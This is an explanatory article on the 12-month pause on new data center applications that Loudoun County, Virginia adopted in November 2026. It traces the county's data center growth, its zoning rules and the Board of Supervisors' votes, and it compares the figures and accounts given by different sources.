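# The 2026 moratorium on new data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia

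## Loudoun County and its data centers

Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburban and rural county west of Washington, D.C., has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. In 2026 it temporarily stopped accepting applications for new ones. On July 22 the Board of Supervisors (the Board), the nine-member elected body that makes county law, voted 6–1 to have staff study a halt, according to *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable. Supervisor Juli Briskman made the motion because she wanted the county to finish rewriting its data center rules first. On November 17 the Board adopted a 12-month pause, counted from September 15, 2026. It covers data centers and substations, the sites that reduce high-voltage electricity to lower voltages for use. The vote was 7–1 with one abstention, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров»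 ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), a Russian summary of trade press reporting. About ten months remained on the day of the vote, which probably explains the title of Yurrita (2026), *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*. American localities have proposed or adopted hundreds of such halts, called moratoria, over the past two years. This one drew national attention because Loudoun has the most data centers and had recruited the industry for almost two decades. *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) linked the vote to a growing backlash against development across Northern Virginia.

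### What a data center is, and what AI has added

A data center is a building full of computers that people and companies use from elsewhere. The computers store files, run websites and business software, and do the calculations behind AI systems. Northern Virginia Magazine described the data centers in Loudoun as "mostly somber, gray, and Brutalist." Rows of diesel generators stand outside in case the power fails.

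The machines run day and night, and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat that the building must remove. A data center therefore needs a large, steady supply of power and a way to cool the machines, which often uses water. This is why the industry usually compares data centers by electrical capacity, in megawatts or gigawatts, rather than by floor area. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

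Demand for data centers was growing well before the AI boom. NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became 'Data Center Alley'* traces it first to cloud computing, which moved data from people's own devices into central facilities, and then to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 added a new source of demand. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and similar companies, which the industry calls "hyperscalers," began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new data centers. By some projections, the industry will spend about $7 trillion on construction by the end of the decade.

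It is less clear how much of Loudoun's own growth comes from AI. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that favors a statewide moratorium, says in its primer *Data Centers in Loudoun* that the generative AI boom accelerated the county's recent growth in electricity use. Mike Turner, the county supervisor for Ashburn, writes in *Loudoun County, Virginia* (2025), a white paper that gives only his own views, that the growth from 2021 to 2025 came largely before AI. The dates mostly support Turner, at least for the buildings, because companies were already developing sites in 2022 that they had bought years earlier. But AI can also raise the load without any new construction, since operators can fill existing rooms with newer chips that draw more power. Turner expects this to happen, and argued a year before the pause that halting construction would not solve the county's electricity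 problem.

### Why they gathered around Ashburn

The history of Loudoun's data centers begins one county to the east, in Fairfax. According to Murph's *Data Center Boom* (2026), the network providers Alternet, PSINet and Sprint ICM worked with Metropolitan Fiber Systems in 1992 to set up MAE-East in an office building in Tysons Corner. MAE-East was one of the first internet exchanges, where separate networks connect and hand traffic to each other. The Piedmont Environmental Council dates it to 1993, and Turner dates it to the late 1990s and credits a Pentagon research agency, but Murph's account is easier to trust because it names the companies and the place. The Pentagon and the CIA, both nearby, relied on technology contractors, and fiber-optic cable had already been laid to meet government demand.

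Loudoun was still mostly forest and farmland, so it had room for development. In the late 1990s the internet companies UUNET and AOL moved their headquarters to Ashburn, in the east of the county, and AOL laid a large fiber network around its campus. The Piedmont Environmental Council dates the county's first data center to 1997. Equinix, which rents out data center space, also set up a campus in the 1990s.

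The dot-com bust then turned out to help, because it left behind empty buildings and a great deal of unused fiber. Data centers close together on good fiber can exchange data with very little delay, or latency, and Turner still describes low latency as the county's main advantage. Amazon was building its first sites there by 2006.

Fiber alone can't explain the cluster. Miami, New York and Los Angeles all have more international circuits than the Washington area, Tim Stronge of the research firm TeleGeography told Cardinal News, a Virginia news site. Loudoun's policies also attracted data centers. Buddy Rizer, who runs the county's economic development department, told NOTUS that the county lost a third of its tax base "almost overnight" in the 2008 financial crisis. Rizer chose data centers to replace it. The county launched the "Data Center Alley" brand, cut its approval process to six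 months, and sent Rizer around the country to pitch to Amazon, Microsoft, Equinix and Digital Realty. It could offer land, cheap power and, from 2010, reclaimed water for cooling, and a 2000 zoning ruling already treated data centers as offices.

The state also helped by exempting data center equipment from sales tax in 2008 for operators that invested at least $75 million and created 100 jobs. The thresholds are now $150 million and 50 jobs. Policymakers expected the exemption to reduce revenue by about $1.5 million. In 2025 it saved data center operators $1.9 billion, making it Virginia's largest tax break. An unnamed data center executive told NOTUS that the exemption gave the state a "leading edge" when their company was choosing where to build.

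### How fast they came and how many there are

Loudoun had 29 data centers by 2007, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*, citing The New York Times. The Piedmont Environmental Council reports an average of six new permits a year up to 2013. In 2014 the Board streamlined its standards for data centers, and the average rose to 14 a year through 2023.

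These averages are only a rough guide. A study by the consultancy Kimley-Horn found 162 data centers with building permits in 2023. Adding 14 a year for ten years would account for 140 of them, leaving 22 from before 2014, but 29 already stood in 2007. The counts must cover different things, perhaps permits in one case and buildings or campuses in another.

Floor area is a steadier measure. Loudoun had 5 million square feet of data center space in 2013, according to GlobeSt's *Northern Virginia Becomes Hot Data Center Hub* (2013). Turner, using data from the county's Commissioner of the Revenue, gives about 21.5 million square feet of permitted space in 2020 and about 47 million in 2025. The average increase was a little over 2 million square feet a year from 2013 to 2020 and about 5 million a year from 2020 to 2025. The earlier rate is probably a bit too high, because permitted space can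 include unfinished buildings.

Whether to include unfinished buildings also explains much of the disagreement about the county's present size:

- ServerNews gives 245 data centers in November 2026, and specifies that they are operating or under construction.
- Murph gives approximately 250 data centers and 51 million square feet.
- w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026) gives more than 250 data centers and 53 million square feet "of data center development," a phrase loose enough to take in space that is still going up.
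- Turner, in October 2025, counted about 200 already built and another 117 in the development pipeline.
- The property data firm CoStar, which mostly tracks large industrial-scale sites, counts 254 operating data centers in all of Virginia and places 58% of them in Loudoun, as Virginia Business reported. That is about 147.

County figures from 2025 show the same problem with floor area. Rizer's *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (2025) lists 43 million square feet with "+6m" beside it. The Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia* gives 49 million, the sum of the two.

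The best working estimates are about 250 data centers, built or under construction, and about 51 million square feet of floor area. The building count is consistent with three of the sources above, and the floor area is the more conservative of the two recent figures. At those totals, each building would average around 200,000 square feet. Fewer data centers are operating, possibly closer to 200. Nearly all of the buildings are in the east of the county, on less than 3% of its land.

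Turner and the Piedmont Environmental Council both put the county's electricity demand at 5.33 gigawatts in 2025, up from 1 gigawatt in 2018. The 2025 figure is nearly a quarter of the load that Dominion Energy, the main electric utility, serves in Virginia. As they word it, the figure covers the whole county and not only its data centers, so it isn't directly comparable to industry rankings, which measure data center capacity across Northern Virginia. In a 2024 ranking by the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, Northern Virginia came first with 4.14 gigawatts, followed by Beijing with 1.86 and Hillsboro, Oregon, with 1.6.

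### Does 70 percent of internet traffic pass through?

Many descriptions of Loudoun include the almost certainly false claim that 70 percent of the world's internet traffic goes through its data centers, or through Northern Virginia. Virginia Places' *Data Centers in Virginia* quotes the state's economic development agency making this claim, and Murph repeats a version of it.

Stronge (2019), in *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?*, tested the claim using several proxies for traffic, because nobody measures the total directly. The Washington area had about 9% of U.S. international internet capacity and about 9% of U.S. data centers by number. Its highest share was only 30 to 40%, for U.S. cloud "availability zones" (the separate clusters of data centers from which cloud companies sell their services).

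Stronge then argued that even if all U.S. traffic passed through Northern Virginia, the region could not carry anywhere near 70% of the world's traffic, because only 23% of the world's international internet capacity connected to the United States. Several years later, Stronge told Cardinal News that the case had become stronger. The U.S. share of international bandwidth use had dropped from 30% in 2019 to 25% by 2024.

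These measures are indirect, and those based on international links leave out traffic that stays inside one country. But Cardinal News also asked people who work with the industry and found nobody who would defend the number. The state development agency did not know where it came from. Mark Gribben, chief legislative analyst at the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (the state legislature's research arm), said the commission had deliberately left it out of its report on data centers. Stronge guesses that the number may have been true in the era of AOL and dial-up.

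A better figure is the commission's own estimate that Northern Virginia had 25% of data center capacity in North America and 13% worldwide, still more than any other region.

### Who decides what gets built

Two county documents govern land use. The Comprehensive Plan describes what the Board wants the county to look like over the next 20 years, but is not legally binding. The Zoning Ordinance, which is binding, divides the county into districts and lists what owners may build in each.

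A use is *by-right* if the ordinance simply allows it in a district. The owner files an *administrative application*, such as a site plan or a building permit, and county staff check it against the written rules. If the project complies, staff must approve it. According to Loudoun County's website, neither the Planning Commission nor the Board reviews these applications, and there is no public hearing.

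A *special exception* is permission for a use that the ordinance allows only case by case. It requires a *legislative application*, one that the Board itself decides. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* describes the steps: staff review the proposal, the Planning Commission holds a public hearing, and then the Board holds another and votes. The Planning Commission only makes a recommendation. A rezoning, which moves a parcel from one district to another, is also a legislative application.

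Companies built much of Data Center Alley by right. The Board ended by-right development for new data centers in March 2025 (Schneider and Stolley, 2025, *Loudoun County, Virginia, Eliminates By-Right Data Center Development*), although some projects already in the pipeline kept that right. New proposals have needed a special exception since then, so even before the moratorium the Board could turn down most new data centers one at a time.

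State law limits what the Board can do, however. Virginia follows the Dillon Rule, under which a locality has only the powers that the state grants it expressly or by necessary implication. The General Assembly, the state legislature, can therefore widen or narrow the county's powers. It can also impose a moratorium itself, and in 2026 legislators considered a bill to temporarily halt data center construction statewide, which they carried over to 2027. County attorney Leo Rogers, who advises the Board on its legal limits, warned in July that Virginia law permits moratoria only in narrow circumstances.

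Authority over electrical infrastructure is also divided. The Board decides whether a substation can go on a given site, but only the State Corporation Commission, the Virginia regulator that also sets electricity rates, has authority over transmission lines. For example, the Board approved the Golden Substation in Sterling by 6–3 on November 5, 2026 (All Virginia News, *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3*, 2026), less than two weeks before adopting the pause. The State Corporation Commission had already approved the overhead lines that will connect to it, over the objections of residents along the route.

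## How a data center gets permission to build

Every data center in Loudoun needs a site plan, a set of drawings that shows where the building, roads, drainage and equipment will go. County staff must approve it before construction starts. On land where data centers are by-right, the owner can begin with the site plan. Elsewhere, the owner must first persuade the Board to grant a special exception or a rezoning.

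### The administrative route

Loudoun County's *Zoning Ordinance* (2024) requires the applicant to give staff any information they need to check whether the building meets the county's data center standards, which cover features such as the façade. Once staff approve the site plan, the owner can apply for building permits.

Staff can refuse a site plan only if it breaks a written rule, and the applicant can usually fix the problem and try again. Objections from neighbors or supervisors are not grounds for refusal. The county introduced a six-month process when it was recruiting the industry. Six months is a rough guide to how long this route takes, although large or complicated projects may well need longer.

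### The legislative route

An application for a special exception or a rezoning goes from staff to the Planning Commission and then to the Board. Only the Board can refuse it. Turner notes that every Board action needs five votes to pass, so an applicant needs a majority of all nine supervisors even if some are absent.

The Board has not always followed the Planning Commission's advice on data centers. The commission recommended against Phase 1, according to the Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy (2026), a local conservation group, but the Board adopted it.

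The Board has much broader grounds for refusal than staff do. Supervisors can consider whether a data center suits its surroundings, and can reject one that meets every written standard. The county has not finished its guidance on how to use this discretion. The Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy reports that staff want Phase 2 to add advice on weighing noise, light, energy, water, air quality and the character of the area. Until then, applicants have little advance indication of what the Board will accept.

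An applicant who is refused permission can sue. Key (2026), in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*, reported on December 4 that two companies had sued the county and the Board over two separate denials.

Pending cases suggest that the legislative route can take years. The county's case numbers appear to include the year of filing. Quantum Park, a proposal for more data centers on Verizon's campus on Waxpool Road, has a 2023 number, and the Piedmont Environmental Council listed the Board's decision for October 20, 2026. Three other proposals with 2024 numbers were still before the Planning Commission in July 2026, at least 18 months after filing. These cases are probably slower than average, since a list of pending cases leaves out any that finished quickly. Applicants also cause some delays by revising their plans. But even a much faster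 case would take longer than six months, and the owner would still need a site plan afterward.

### How data centers came to count as offices

The county's 1993 zoning ordinance didn't mention data centers, so the zoning administrator, the official who interprets the ordinance, had to decide which listed use they most resembled. In 2000 the administrator decided that they were similar to office buildings, which made them a by-right use wherever the ordinance allowed office parks.

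The ruling may have looked minor at the time. Turner points out that office parks were then a "hot trend" and the county had few data centers. A small data center could also pass for an office from the street. But office parks often sit close to homes because their workers leave in the evening, while a data center runs all night. One official made the ruling by interpreting an old text, so the Board itself had not yet decided where data centers should go.

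That changed in 2014, when a zoning amendment, ZOAM 2013-0003, defined "data center" as a separate use and made it by-right in five of the county's 41 zoning districts, according to Murph. (Turner says the ordinance first mentioned data centers in 2003, which is compatible with this if the earlier text didn't define them.) The number of districts is a poor measure of how much land was available. Later amendments show that the by-right districts included industrial land, office parks and research parks, where a data center company would most likely look for a site.

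The Board also approved design standards for data centers in 2014. Residents had raised concerns about noise and distance from homes at a public session with industry representatives, but the Board did not pass provisions that would have required significant noise testing and large setbacks (minimum distances between a building and its neighbors). So the supervisors knew about both problems roughly a decade before they ended by-right approval.

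### The limits of 2022 and 2023

In a February 2022 memo prepared alongside a study of data center land, county staff recommended tighter rules suited to the "unique nature" of data centers compared with other industrial uses (Loudoun County, 2022). The Board's Transportation and Land Use Committee then held three meetings on where data centers were located, where more could go and how to manage them.

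On September 20, 2022, the Board accepted most of the committee's recommendations, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County, Virginia, Board Revises Data Center Policies and Regulations*. The Comprehensive Plan divides the county into "place types," areas meant to share a certain character. The Board told staff to write rules that would keep data centers out of three suburban place types, two for neighborhoods and one for mixed uses. It also asked for standards on building design and on how close data centers could come to existing or planned homes. Staff were to redraw the place type boundaries around data centers already in those areas to protect them.

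The hardest question was how to treat land that companies had bought but not yet asked to build on. Data Center Frontier's *Loudoun County Prepares New Rules for Where Data Centers Should Be Built* reported 13 such properties in the suburban mixed use areas. Supervisor Tony Buffington argued that the county shouldn't change what owners could do with land they had already bought. His objection has some force, because buyers pay partly for the by-right uses of a property. But data center companies buy sites in the county years ahead, so it could hardly change its rules at all if it had to exempt land they had already bought.

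The 2022 vote mostly gave instructions to staff, and by-right construction continued while they worked. The Board adopted binding limits in December 2023 as part of a new zoning ordinance. The ordinance set stricter construction and performance standards and required a special exception for data centers in office parks and in research and development parks. It also stopped allowing them in town centers (Turner 2025, *Data Center Growth and Energy Constraints*, a slide summary of the white paper). These changes effectively reversed the 2000 ruling for land under the new ordinance, although some applications already under way stayed under the older rules. Data centers were still allowed by right on industrial land.

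### What Phase 1 changed in March 2025

Phase 1 closed the industrial districts too. The Board held a public hearing on February 12, 2025, discussed the proposal again on March 4 and adopted it on March 18 by 7–2. By then, staff counted 46 million square feet of data centers that were standing or had building permits, and another 61.5 million that owners could build, which would more than double the total, according to *Loudoun County supervisors shake up data center regulations* (Janney, 2025). Staff called the second figure "unconstrained" because power shortages or a weaker market could keep much of that space from being built.

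Caleb Kershner and Kristen Umstattd voted no. Kershner called the change "Loudoun County Zoning roulette" and argued that the uncertainty would hurt every business in the county. Umstattd worried about taking by-right options away from companies that had invested in the county and reminded colleagues how much revenue those companies brought in. Supporters of the change mostly objected to where data centers were going. Matthew Letourneau, for example, had consistently backed them in suitable places but thought many were in the wrong ones. Phyllis Randall, who chairs the Board, said that explaining how data centers lowered taxes used to satisfy residents who complained, but that some now answered that they would rather pay higher taxes.

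Kershner was right that a special exception is less predictable than a checklist, but this is largely intentional, because a checklist can't rule out every bad location in advance. Clear standards for special exceptions would reduce the uncertainty without bringing back automatic approval. This is one reason the unfinished Phase 2 matters to developers as well as residents.

Phase 1 consisted of two amendments, which Loudoun County's *Phase 1* sets out:

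- The zoning amendment, ZOAM-2024-0001, requires a special exception for data centers in three districts: Industrial Park, General Industry, and Mineral Resources-Heavy Industry.
- The plan amendment, CPAM-2024-0001, makes data centers a "conditional" use in the Comprehensive Plan. In several place types the plan had previously listed them as "core" or "complementary" uses, McGuireWoods explains, meaning roughly that they belonged there or fitted in with what did.

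Only the zoning amendment could end by-right approval, because the Comprehensive Plan isn't binding and staff can't reject a site plan for conflicting with it. When the Board adopted a new Comprehensive Plan in 2019 with a wide range of criteria for data centers, staff still had to apply the older zoning ordinance until 2023.

When an application reaches the Board, supervisors use the Comprehensive Plan as a guide to what belongs where. If the plan had still listed data centers as a core use, an applicant could have argued that the county's own policy favored approval. Under the amended ordinance, applications go to the Board, and the amended plan gives supervisors a reason to look at them skeptically.

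Some pending applications kept the administrative route after the vote, and the Piedmont Environmental Council notes that by-right approval can also survive where an earlier zoning ordinance still applies. Many accounts of the vote, including one by Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, therefore overstate it slightly when they describe it as requiring Board approval for every data center.

Amazon tried to build in one of those areas in 2026. In March a subsidiary bought George Washington University's 111-acre campus in Ashburn for about $427.3 million (JoJack, 2026, *Amazon data center campus plan for Ashburn hits Loudoun opposition*). On July 28 Amazon filed a site plan for four data centers totaling more than 800,000 square feet. The campus lies in a special tax district along Route 28, so a 1972 ordinance still governs it. According to Supervisor Briskman, the 2000 ruling treats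 data centers as offices under that ordinance, which could have let Amazon build without a hearing or a vote.

Two days after the filing, zoning administrator Teresa Miller issued an opinion that the 2000 policy was obsolete. Rizer, who had recruited the industry to Loudoun but publicly opposed this project, had requested the opinion. In October Amazon agreed to withdraw the four buildings, give the county 25 acres worth $65 million and contribute $5 million for housing, according to Potomac Local News' *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn* (2026). The withdrawal left open whether Miller's opinion would have survived a legal challenge. If not, owners of similar land may still have a way around Phase 1.

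### How data centers ended up beside homes

Turner blames outdated rules. The county did not fully update its Comprehensive Plan between 2001 and 2019, or its Zoning Ordinance between 2003 and 2023. In those two decades, the county's data center industry grew from almost nothing to the largest in the world. Turner told Murph that data centers began to run out of industrial land around 2015. Companies then bought sites in office parks, which planners had meant to be "nestled in among residential neighborhoods," and the 2000 ruling let them build there by right. Many started building around 2022, when the new Comprehensive Plan was in force but the new ordinance was not. Turner, who joined the Board in 2020, writes that this mismatch "seriously limited" the Board's ability to manage the growth.

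This explains the office parks well, since owners there didn't need the Board's permission, but it is a weaker explanation for the rest. The Piedmont Environmental Council counts 38 rezonings that the Board approved explicitly for data centers over the past decade, and another 36 that made them possible. They include True North in 2018, Ashburn Corporate Center in 2019 and several technology parks between 2020 and 2022. The Board also allowed denser development on land where data centers were already by-right. Two more rezonings, Cross Mill Center in Leesburg and Arcola Grove in Dulles, passed in the year before the council published its count, when opposition was already strong.

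The council, which counted 74 rezonings, campaigns against further growth. A rezoning can cover one building, several or none, so the count doesn't show what share of the county's data centers stand on land that the Board rezoned for them, or how many are near homes. But each rezoning needed a public hearing and a vote by the Board, which could have refused it.

A by-right data center may also depend on an earlier Board's decision to rezone the land. Before March 2025, if the Board moved a parcel into an industrial district, the owner could often build a data center there with only a site plan, and the building would count as by-right.

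The Board had a part in the dispute between the Vantage VA2 data center in Sterling and its neighbors. In early 2022, Vantage proposed a 354,502-square-foot data center on 18 acres, 17 of them already zoned industrial and one zoned for single-family homes. A few months later, it asked for a rezoning and a special exception to enlarge the building to 803,085 square feet, more than twice the original size. Murph reports that the county approved the request and that a resident about 200 yards away now complains of constant noise. Murph also describes the facility as built by right, which may be true of the original proposal, but the larger building needed the county's approval.

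The Board could have acted sooner, too. Its 2014 amendment shows that it could change the rules for data centers without rewriting the whole ordinance. Phase 1 was another targeted amendment, and it took about 13 months from the Board's approval of the project plan in February 2024 to the final vote. A similar amendment in 2016 or 2017 could have covered many of the office park sites before companies built on them. Turner acknowledges that earlier Boards fully supported the recruitment campaign, understandably, given the tax revenue. The old rules let companies build beside homes without a vote, and supervisors left those rules in place while approving more land for the industry.

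### The same building in 2023 and in 2026

Suppose a company owns a parcel in an industrial park district and wants to build a 200,000-square-foot data center, about average for the county. The nearest homes are 300 feet away.

In June 2023 the company files a site plan. Staff check the building's distance from the homes, among other things. The minimum was then 200 feet, according to a letter from the head of the local chamber of commerce quoted in Data Center Dynamics, so the building passes. If everything else conforms, staff approve the site plan and the company applies for building permits. At the county's old pace of six months, it could have approval around the end of the year. Neighbors get no hearing, and the county supervisors don't vote on the project.

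In June 2026, the company has to apply for a special exception before staff can approve the same site plan. Staff write a report on how the building would affect the area, and neighbors can speak to the Planning Commission and again to the Board. The company needs five supervisors to vote yes, and supervisors can vote no if they think 300 feet is too close, even if the written minimum is still lower. If the case moves as slowly as those with 2024 case numbers, the Board might not vote until 2028. If the company waits until after September 15, the pause stops it from applying.

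The change also affects companies that are willing to negotiate. Turner writes that in March 2024 the Board rejected a 600-megawatt data center next to a residential neighborhood. Its size was 4.9 million square feet according to the white paper, but 2.9 million according to Turner's slides. The applicant then proposed 1.3 million square feet, the size it could build by right, and kept the environmental commitments it had offered for the larger project. The Board approved that version. It had little reason to insist on a smaller one, because the applicant could have withdrawn its application and built the same 1.3 million square feet without the commitments. Under the 2026 rules, a company in that position could not build by right, so the Board could ask for a smaller building or a greater distance from the homes, or reject the data center.

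## The votes from July to November 2026

By the summer of 2026 the Board could refuse most new data centers, but it had no detailed standards for deciding which to refuse. Phase 2 was to supply those standards by the end of the year. The Board approved the Phase 2 work plan in September 2025, with only Umstattd not in favor, and staff expected a final vote in December 2026, according to Clifton in *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan*. The project manager warned that even one extra work session might push the vote into 2027.

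Venable notes that by July the county expected to finish the new standards in spring 2027. Until then, the Board would have to judge each new application by standards it had already decided to replace. Juli Briskman, who represents the Algonkian District, proposed to stop processing applications in the meantime.

### What the Board ordered on July 22

Briskman's motion directed staff to study a pause on processing data center applications, including those for substations, until the new standards were ready. Based on a press release, w.media reported that staff were to return on September 15 with a legal analysis from the County Attorney's Office and an agenda item establishing a pause. Barrett (2026), in the local news roundup *Data Centers in Northern Virginia*, describes the vote as an order to study whether a moratorium would be legal. These accounts are compatible, since the Board wanted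 both a measure it could vote on and advice on whether it could lawfully adopt one.

After the July vote, companies could still file applications, and staff still had to process them. Amazon filed its site plan for the George Washington University campus six days after the vote.

The 6–1 result accounts for seven of the nine supervisors. The Board needs five votes to pass anything, so there was already a potential majority for a pause in July. But voting for a study is easier than voting for a halt, particularly just after a legal warning from the county attorney. According to a ServerNews summary of a Data Center Dynamics report, the one supervisor who voted no could not imagine the county avoiding a lawsuit if it went ahead. The summary did not name the supervisor.

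Explaining the motion in News From The States' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026), Briskman said that the community had "basically been begging us to do something" about data center growth, and that residents saw no balance between the benefits and the harm. Briskman also acknowledged in the press release that the industry had become important to the local economy. The motion asked the county to settle its rules before considering more data centers.

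### The Spring Valley rejection

Around the same time, the Planning Commission rejected Spring Valley Technology Park, a 3.25-million-square-foot campus proposed by the developer Active Infrastructure, as Barrett reports. The campus would have equaled about 16 data centers of the county's average size, which is around 200,000 square feet. It would have added roughly 6% to the county's total data center floor area, or about eight months of growth at the recent rate.

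The Data Center Dynamics headline slightly overstated the rejection by attributing it to the county. The commission only advises the Board, which had overruled it on Phase 1. Still, the vote shows that skepticism about new data centers extended beyond the elected supervisors, and that the county could resist projects one application at a time, without a moratorium.

Local politics had also shifted in neighboring Prince William County, where supervisors voted 8–0 in July to deny a plan for a data center campus of nearly 2,000 acres. On July 23, the day after the Loudoun vote, the television station WJLA reported that homeowners in Sterling had endured hours of humming and diesel exhaust from a Vantage data center after a generator outage. None of this proves why any supervisor voted for Briskman's motion, but it makes the lopsided result less surprising.

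### August and September

In August the Board still said that Virginia law gave it no power to impose the moratorium Briskman wanted, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County weighs data center pause as Spanberger opposes statewide ban*. The Board had asked staff to look for another way to pause applications while they worked on the new rules.

Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed a statewide moratorium but said some Virginia localities might choose not to welcome data centers, or even to create a moratorium. "That is a local choice," she said, adding that the state's job was to set high standards. Loudoun, however, believed state law did not let it make that choice. Spanberger was answering a policy question, not giving a legal opinion, so her remark did little to resolve the county's problem.

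The next dispute was over 23 data center projects that the Board had already exempted. Briskman and Supervisor Laura TeKrony wanted them to go through public hearings and a Board vote, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. On September 1 the Board postponed the proposal, asked the county attorney to review it, and planned to return to it on October 6. Supervisors said they wanted to avoid lawsuits.

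That proposal was separate from the pause. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* describes the 23 projects as predating a "moratorium" on data centers, but no moratorium existed on September 1. The term evidently refers to Phase 1, which still let companies apply. The exemptions were apparently still in place on November 20, when ServerNews described their removal as a future possibility.

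The postponement suggests that supervisors were reluctant to take permission away from companies that already had it, at least without firmer legal advice. A pause on new applications was easier for them to accept because it delayed companies that had not yet won approval.

The Board adopted the pause on November 17 but counted it from September 15, the date staff were due to bring it back to the Board. Reports of the vote do not explain the two-month gap. The Board may have taken a preliminary step on September 15, or it may have chosen the date afterward. Either way, the earlier start date reduced what companies that saw the moratorium coming could gain by rushing in applications during October and early November.

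### October: Amazon withdraws, and Randall and Reid argue over responsibility

Amazon withdrew from the George Washington University campus midway through this period. Alnwick (2026), in *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*, called it a major development for the residents and elected officials who had fought the project. The withdrawal also spared both sides a lengthy legal battle. Supervisors could reasonably have concluded that a large company would sometimes negotiate instead of suing, but one settlement over an unusual site is weak evidence of how other companies would react to a countywide pause.

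Two Democrats also argued publicly in October about who had allowed the industry to grow so large. Phyllis Randall, the Board's chair, had pointed to the General Assembly's actions and to a decision an unelected official made 26 years earlier. David Reid, a member of the House of Delegates, the state legislature's lower chamber, replied in an op-ed that distinguished the county's responsibilities from the state's, according to All Virginia News' *David Reid Responds to Phyllis Randall on Data Center Responsibilities* (2026), a brief unsigned summary.

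The official was presumably the zoning administrator who issued the 2000 ruling. Randall was right that the ruling mattered and that the state shares responsibility. But later Boards chose to keep by-right approval and rezoned more land for data centers, so the county bears most of the responsibility for where they were built. The state is more responsible for the incentives that attracted them and the legal limits on stopping more.

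The remedy depended on which explanation was right. If the trouble came mainly from county zoning, the Board could fix much of it by finishing Phase 2, but if it came mainly from state law, the county would still have to wait for the General Assembly, even with a well-drafted pause.

### The vote on November 17

At a Board meeting in the run-up to the vote, Turner argued that the existing data center rules might need updating and that the county needed to reset how it thought about regulation, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun Supervisor Mike Turner Advocates Updated Data Center Regulations* (2026), another unsigned summary. Turner had written a year earlier that halting construction would not solve the county's electricity problem. The two positions are consistent, since a supervisor can want time to rewrite the rules without expecting the delay to produce more power.

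The Board adopted the pause on the night of Tuesday, November 17, by a vote of seven to one, with one abstention. ServerNews, again relaying Data Center Dynamics, and EcoPortal's Spanish-language report *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026) give the same totals, but neither names the supervisor who voted no or the one who abstained. Kershner and Umstattd had opposed Phase 1, but they may not have been those two supervisors, because a supervisor could easily oppose permanently ending by-right approval and still support pausing applications for a year.

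The Board said it wanted time to complete the review of its data center policies and regulations, EcoPortal reports. Briskman had given the same reason in July.

### What changed between the study and the adoption

Six supervisors voted for the study in July and seven voted for the pause, with one opposed each time. Of the two supervisors missing from the July count, one may have voted for the pause and the other abstained, without anyone having changed their mind, though this can't be confirmed from the totals.

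The July proposal would have paused applications until the county finished its standards, with no fixed end date. The measure adopted in November ends in September 2027. According to w.media, the July proposal also covered site plans, which staff handle as administrative applications. EcoPortal says the adopted pause applies to legislative applications, which the Board decides itself, and that the Board may consider exceptions for grid reliability.

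The most likely explanation is that supervisors who already wanted a pause needed a version they thought they could defend. A limited pause on the Board's own decisions looks less drastic than an open-ended halt to all applications, including those that staff must approve if they meet the rules. This is an inference from how the proposal changed, and no supervisor is known to have given this reason.

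The delay to Phase 2 also strengthened the case for a moratorium. The original target of December 2026 would have left less than five months between Briskman's motion and the new standards. With the target moved to spring 2027, developers could submit many more applications under the old standards. The September end date leaves the county a few months to spare if it misses the target again.

There is much less evidence that the 2026 elections decided the Board's vote. The congressional midterms were held on November 3, two weeks before the pause. ServerNews reports that data centers had become an important campaign issue, but it does not connect the campaign to the vote. Six supervisors had already supported Briskman's motion more than three months before election day, so the push for a pause began before the midterms, though the elections may have made supervisors more comfortable voting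 yes.

The next county election, in November 2027, may matter more. All nine supervisors' seats, which carry four-year terms, will be on the ballot about seven weeks after the pause ends. Candidates will probably have to defend the new standards or explain why the county still hasn't finished them. ServerNews reports that the county will need several more months after the pause to work through the backlog of applications. Some of those applications could therefore go to a newly elected Board, which may see them differently.

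### The arguments over the pause

Briskman argued mainly that rules should come before growth. But the Board has been able to reject most new data centers since March 2025, which weakens the case for refusing new applications.

Any data center that the Board approved before finishing Phase 2 could keep the weaknesses of the old standards for decades. Supervisors could try to negotiate better conditions project by project, but without agreed standards they might ask for quite different things from similar applicants. Staff would also have to review new proposals while rewriting the rules for them. These are good reasons for a short delay, but they become weaker the longer Phase 2 takes, because the county, not the companies, controls the timetable.

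Briskman also told FOX 5 DC that data center companies were "gobbling up all the land" that Loudoun could put to better use. "It feels like we've industrialized our county," Briskman said, adding that people moved there for the schools and to own a "dream home," not to live next to a data center. Nearly all the data centers stand on less than 3% of the county, but they are concentrated in Ashburn and Sterling, where they compete with homes, shops and offices for the remaining sites.

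The supervisor who voted no in July was concerned that the county would be sued. Companies have since sued the county, but no known suit challenges the pause. The two suits that Key reported on December 4 challenge the denial of individual applications. They give the prediction some support, because they show that companies in this market are willing to sue. They also weaken it as an argument against the pause, because the county evidently faces lawsuits when it decides applications too.

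At the September 1 meeting, Nicole Riley represented the Data Center Coalition, the trade association of data center owners and operators. Speaking about the 23 exempted projects, she said the county could damage the reputation of Loudoun businesses "because you are just creating uncertainty," FOX 5 DC reported. At the November meeting, a coalition representative argued against the pause, warning that an abrupt change of course would create uncertainty, provoke litigation and disrupt investment plans, according to ServerNews. EcoPortal reported that the coalition also expected harm to employment.

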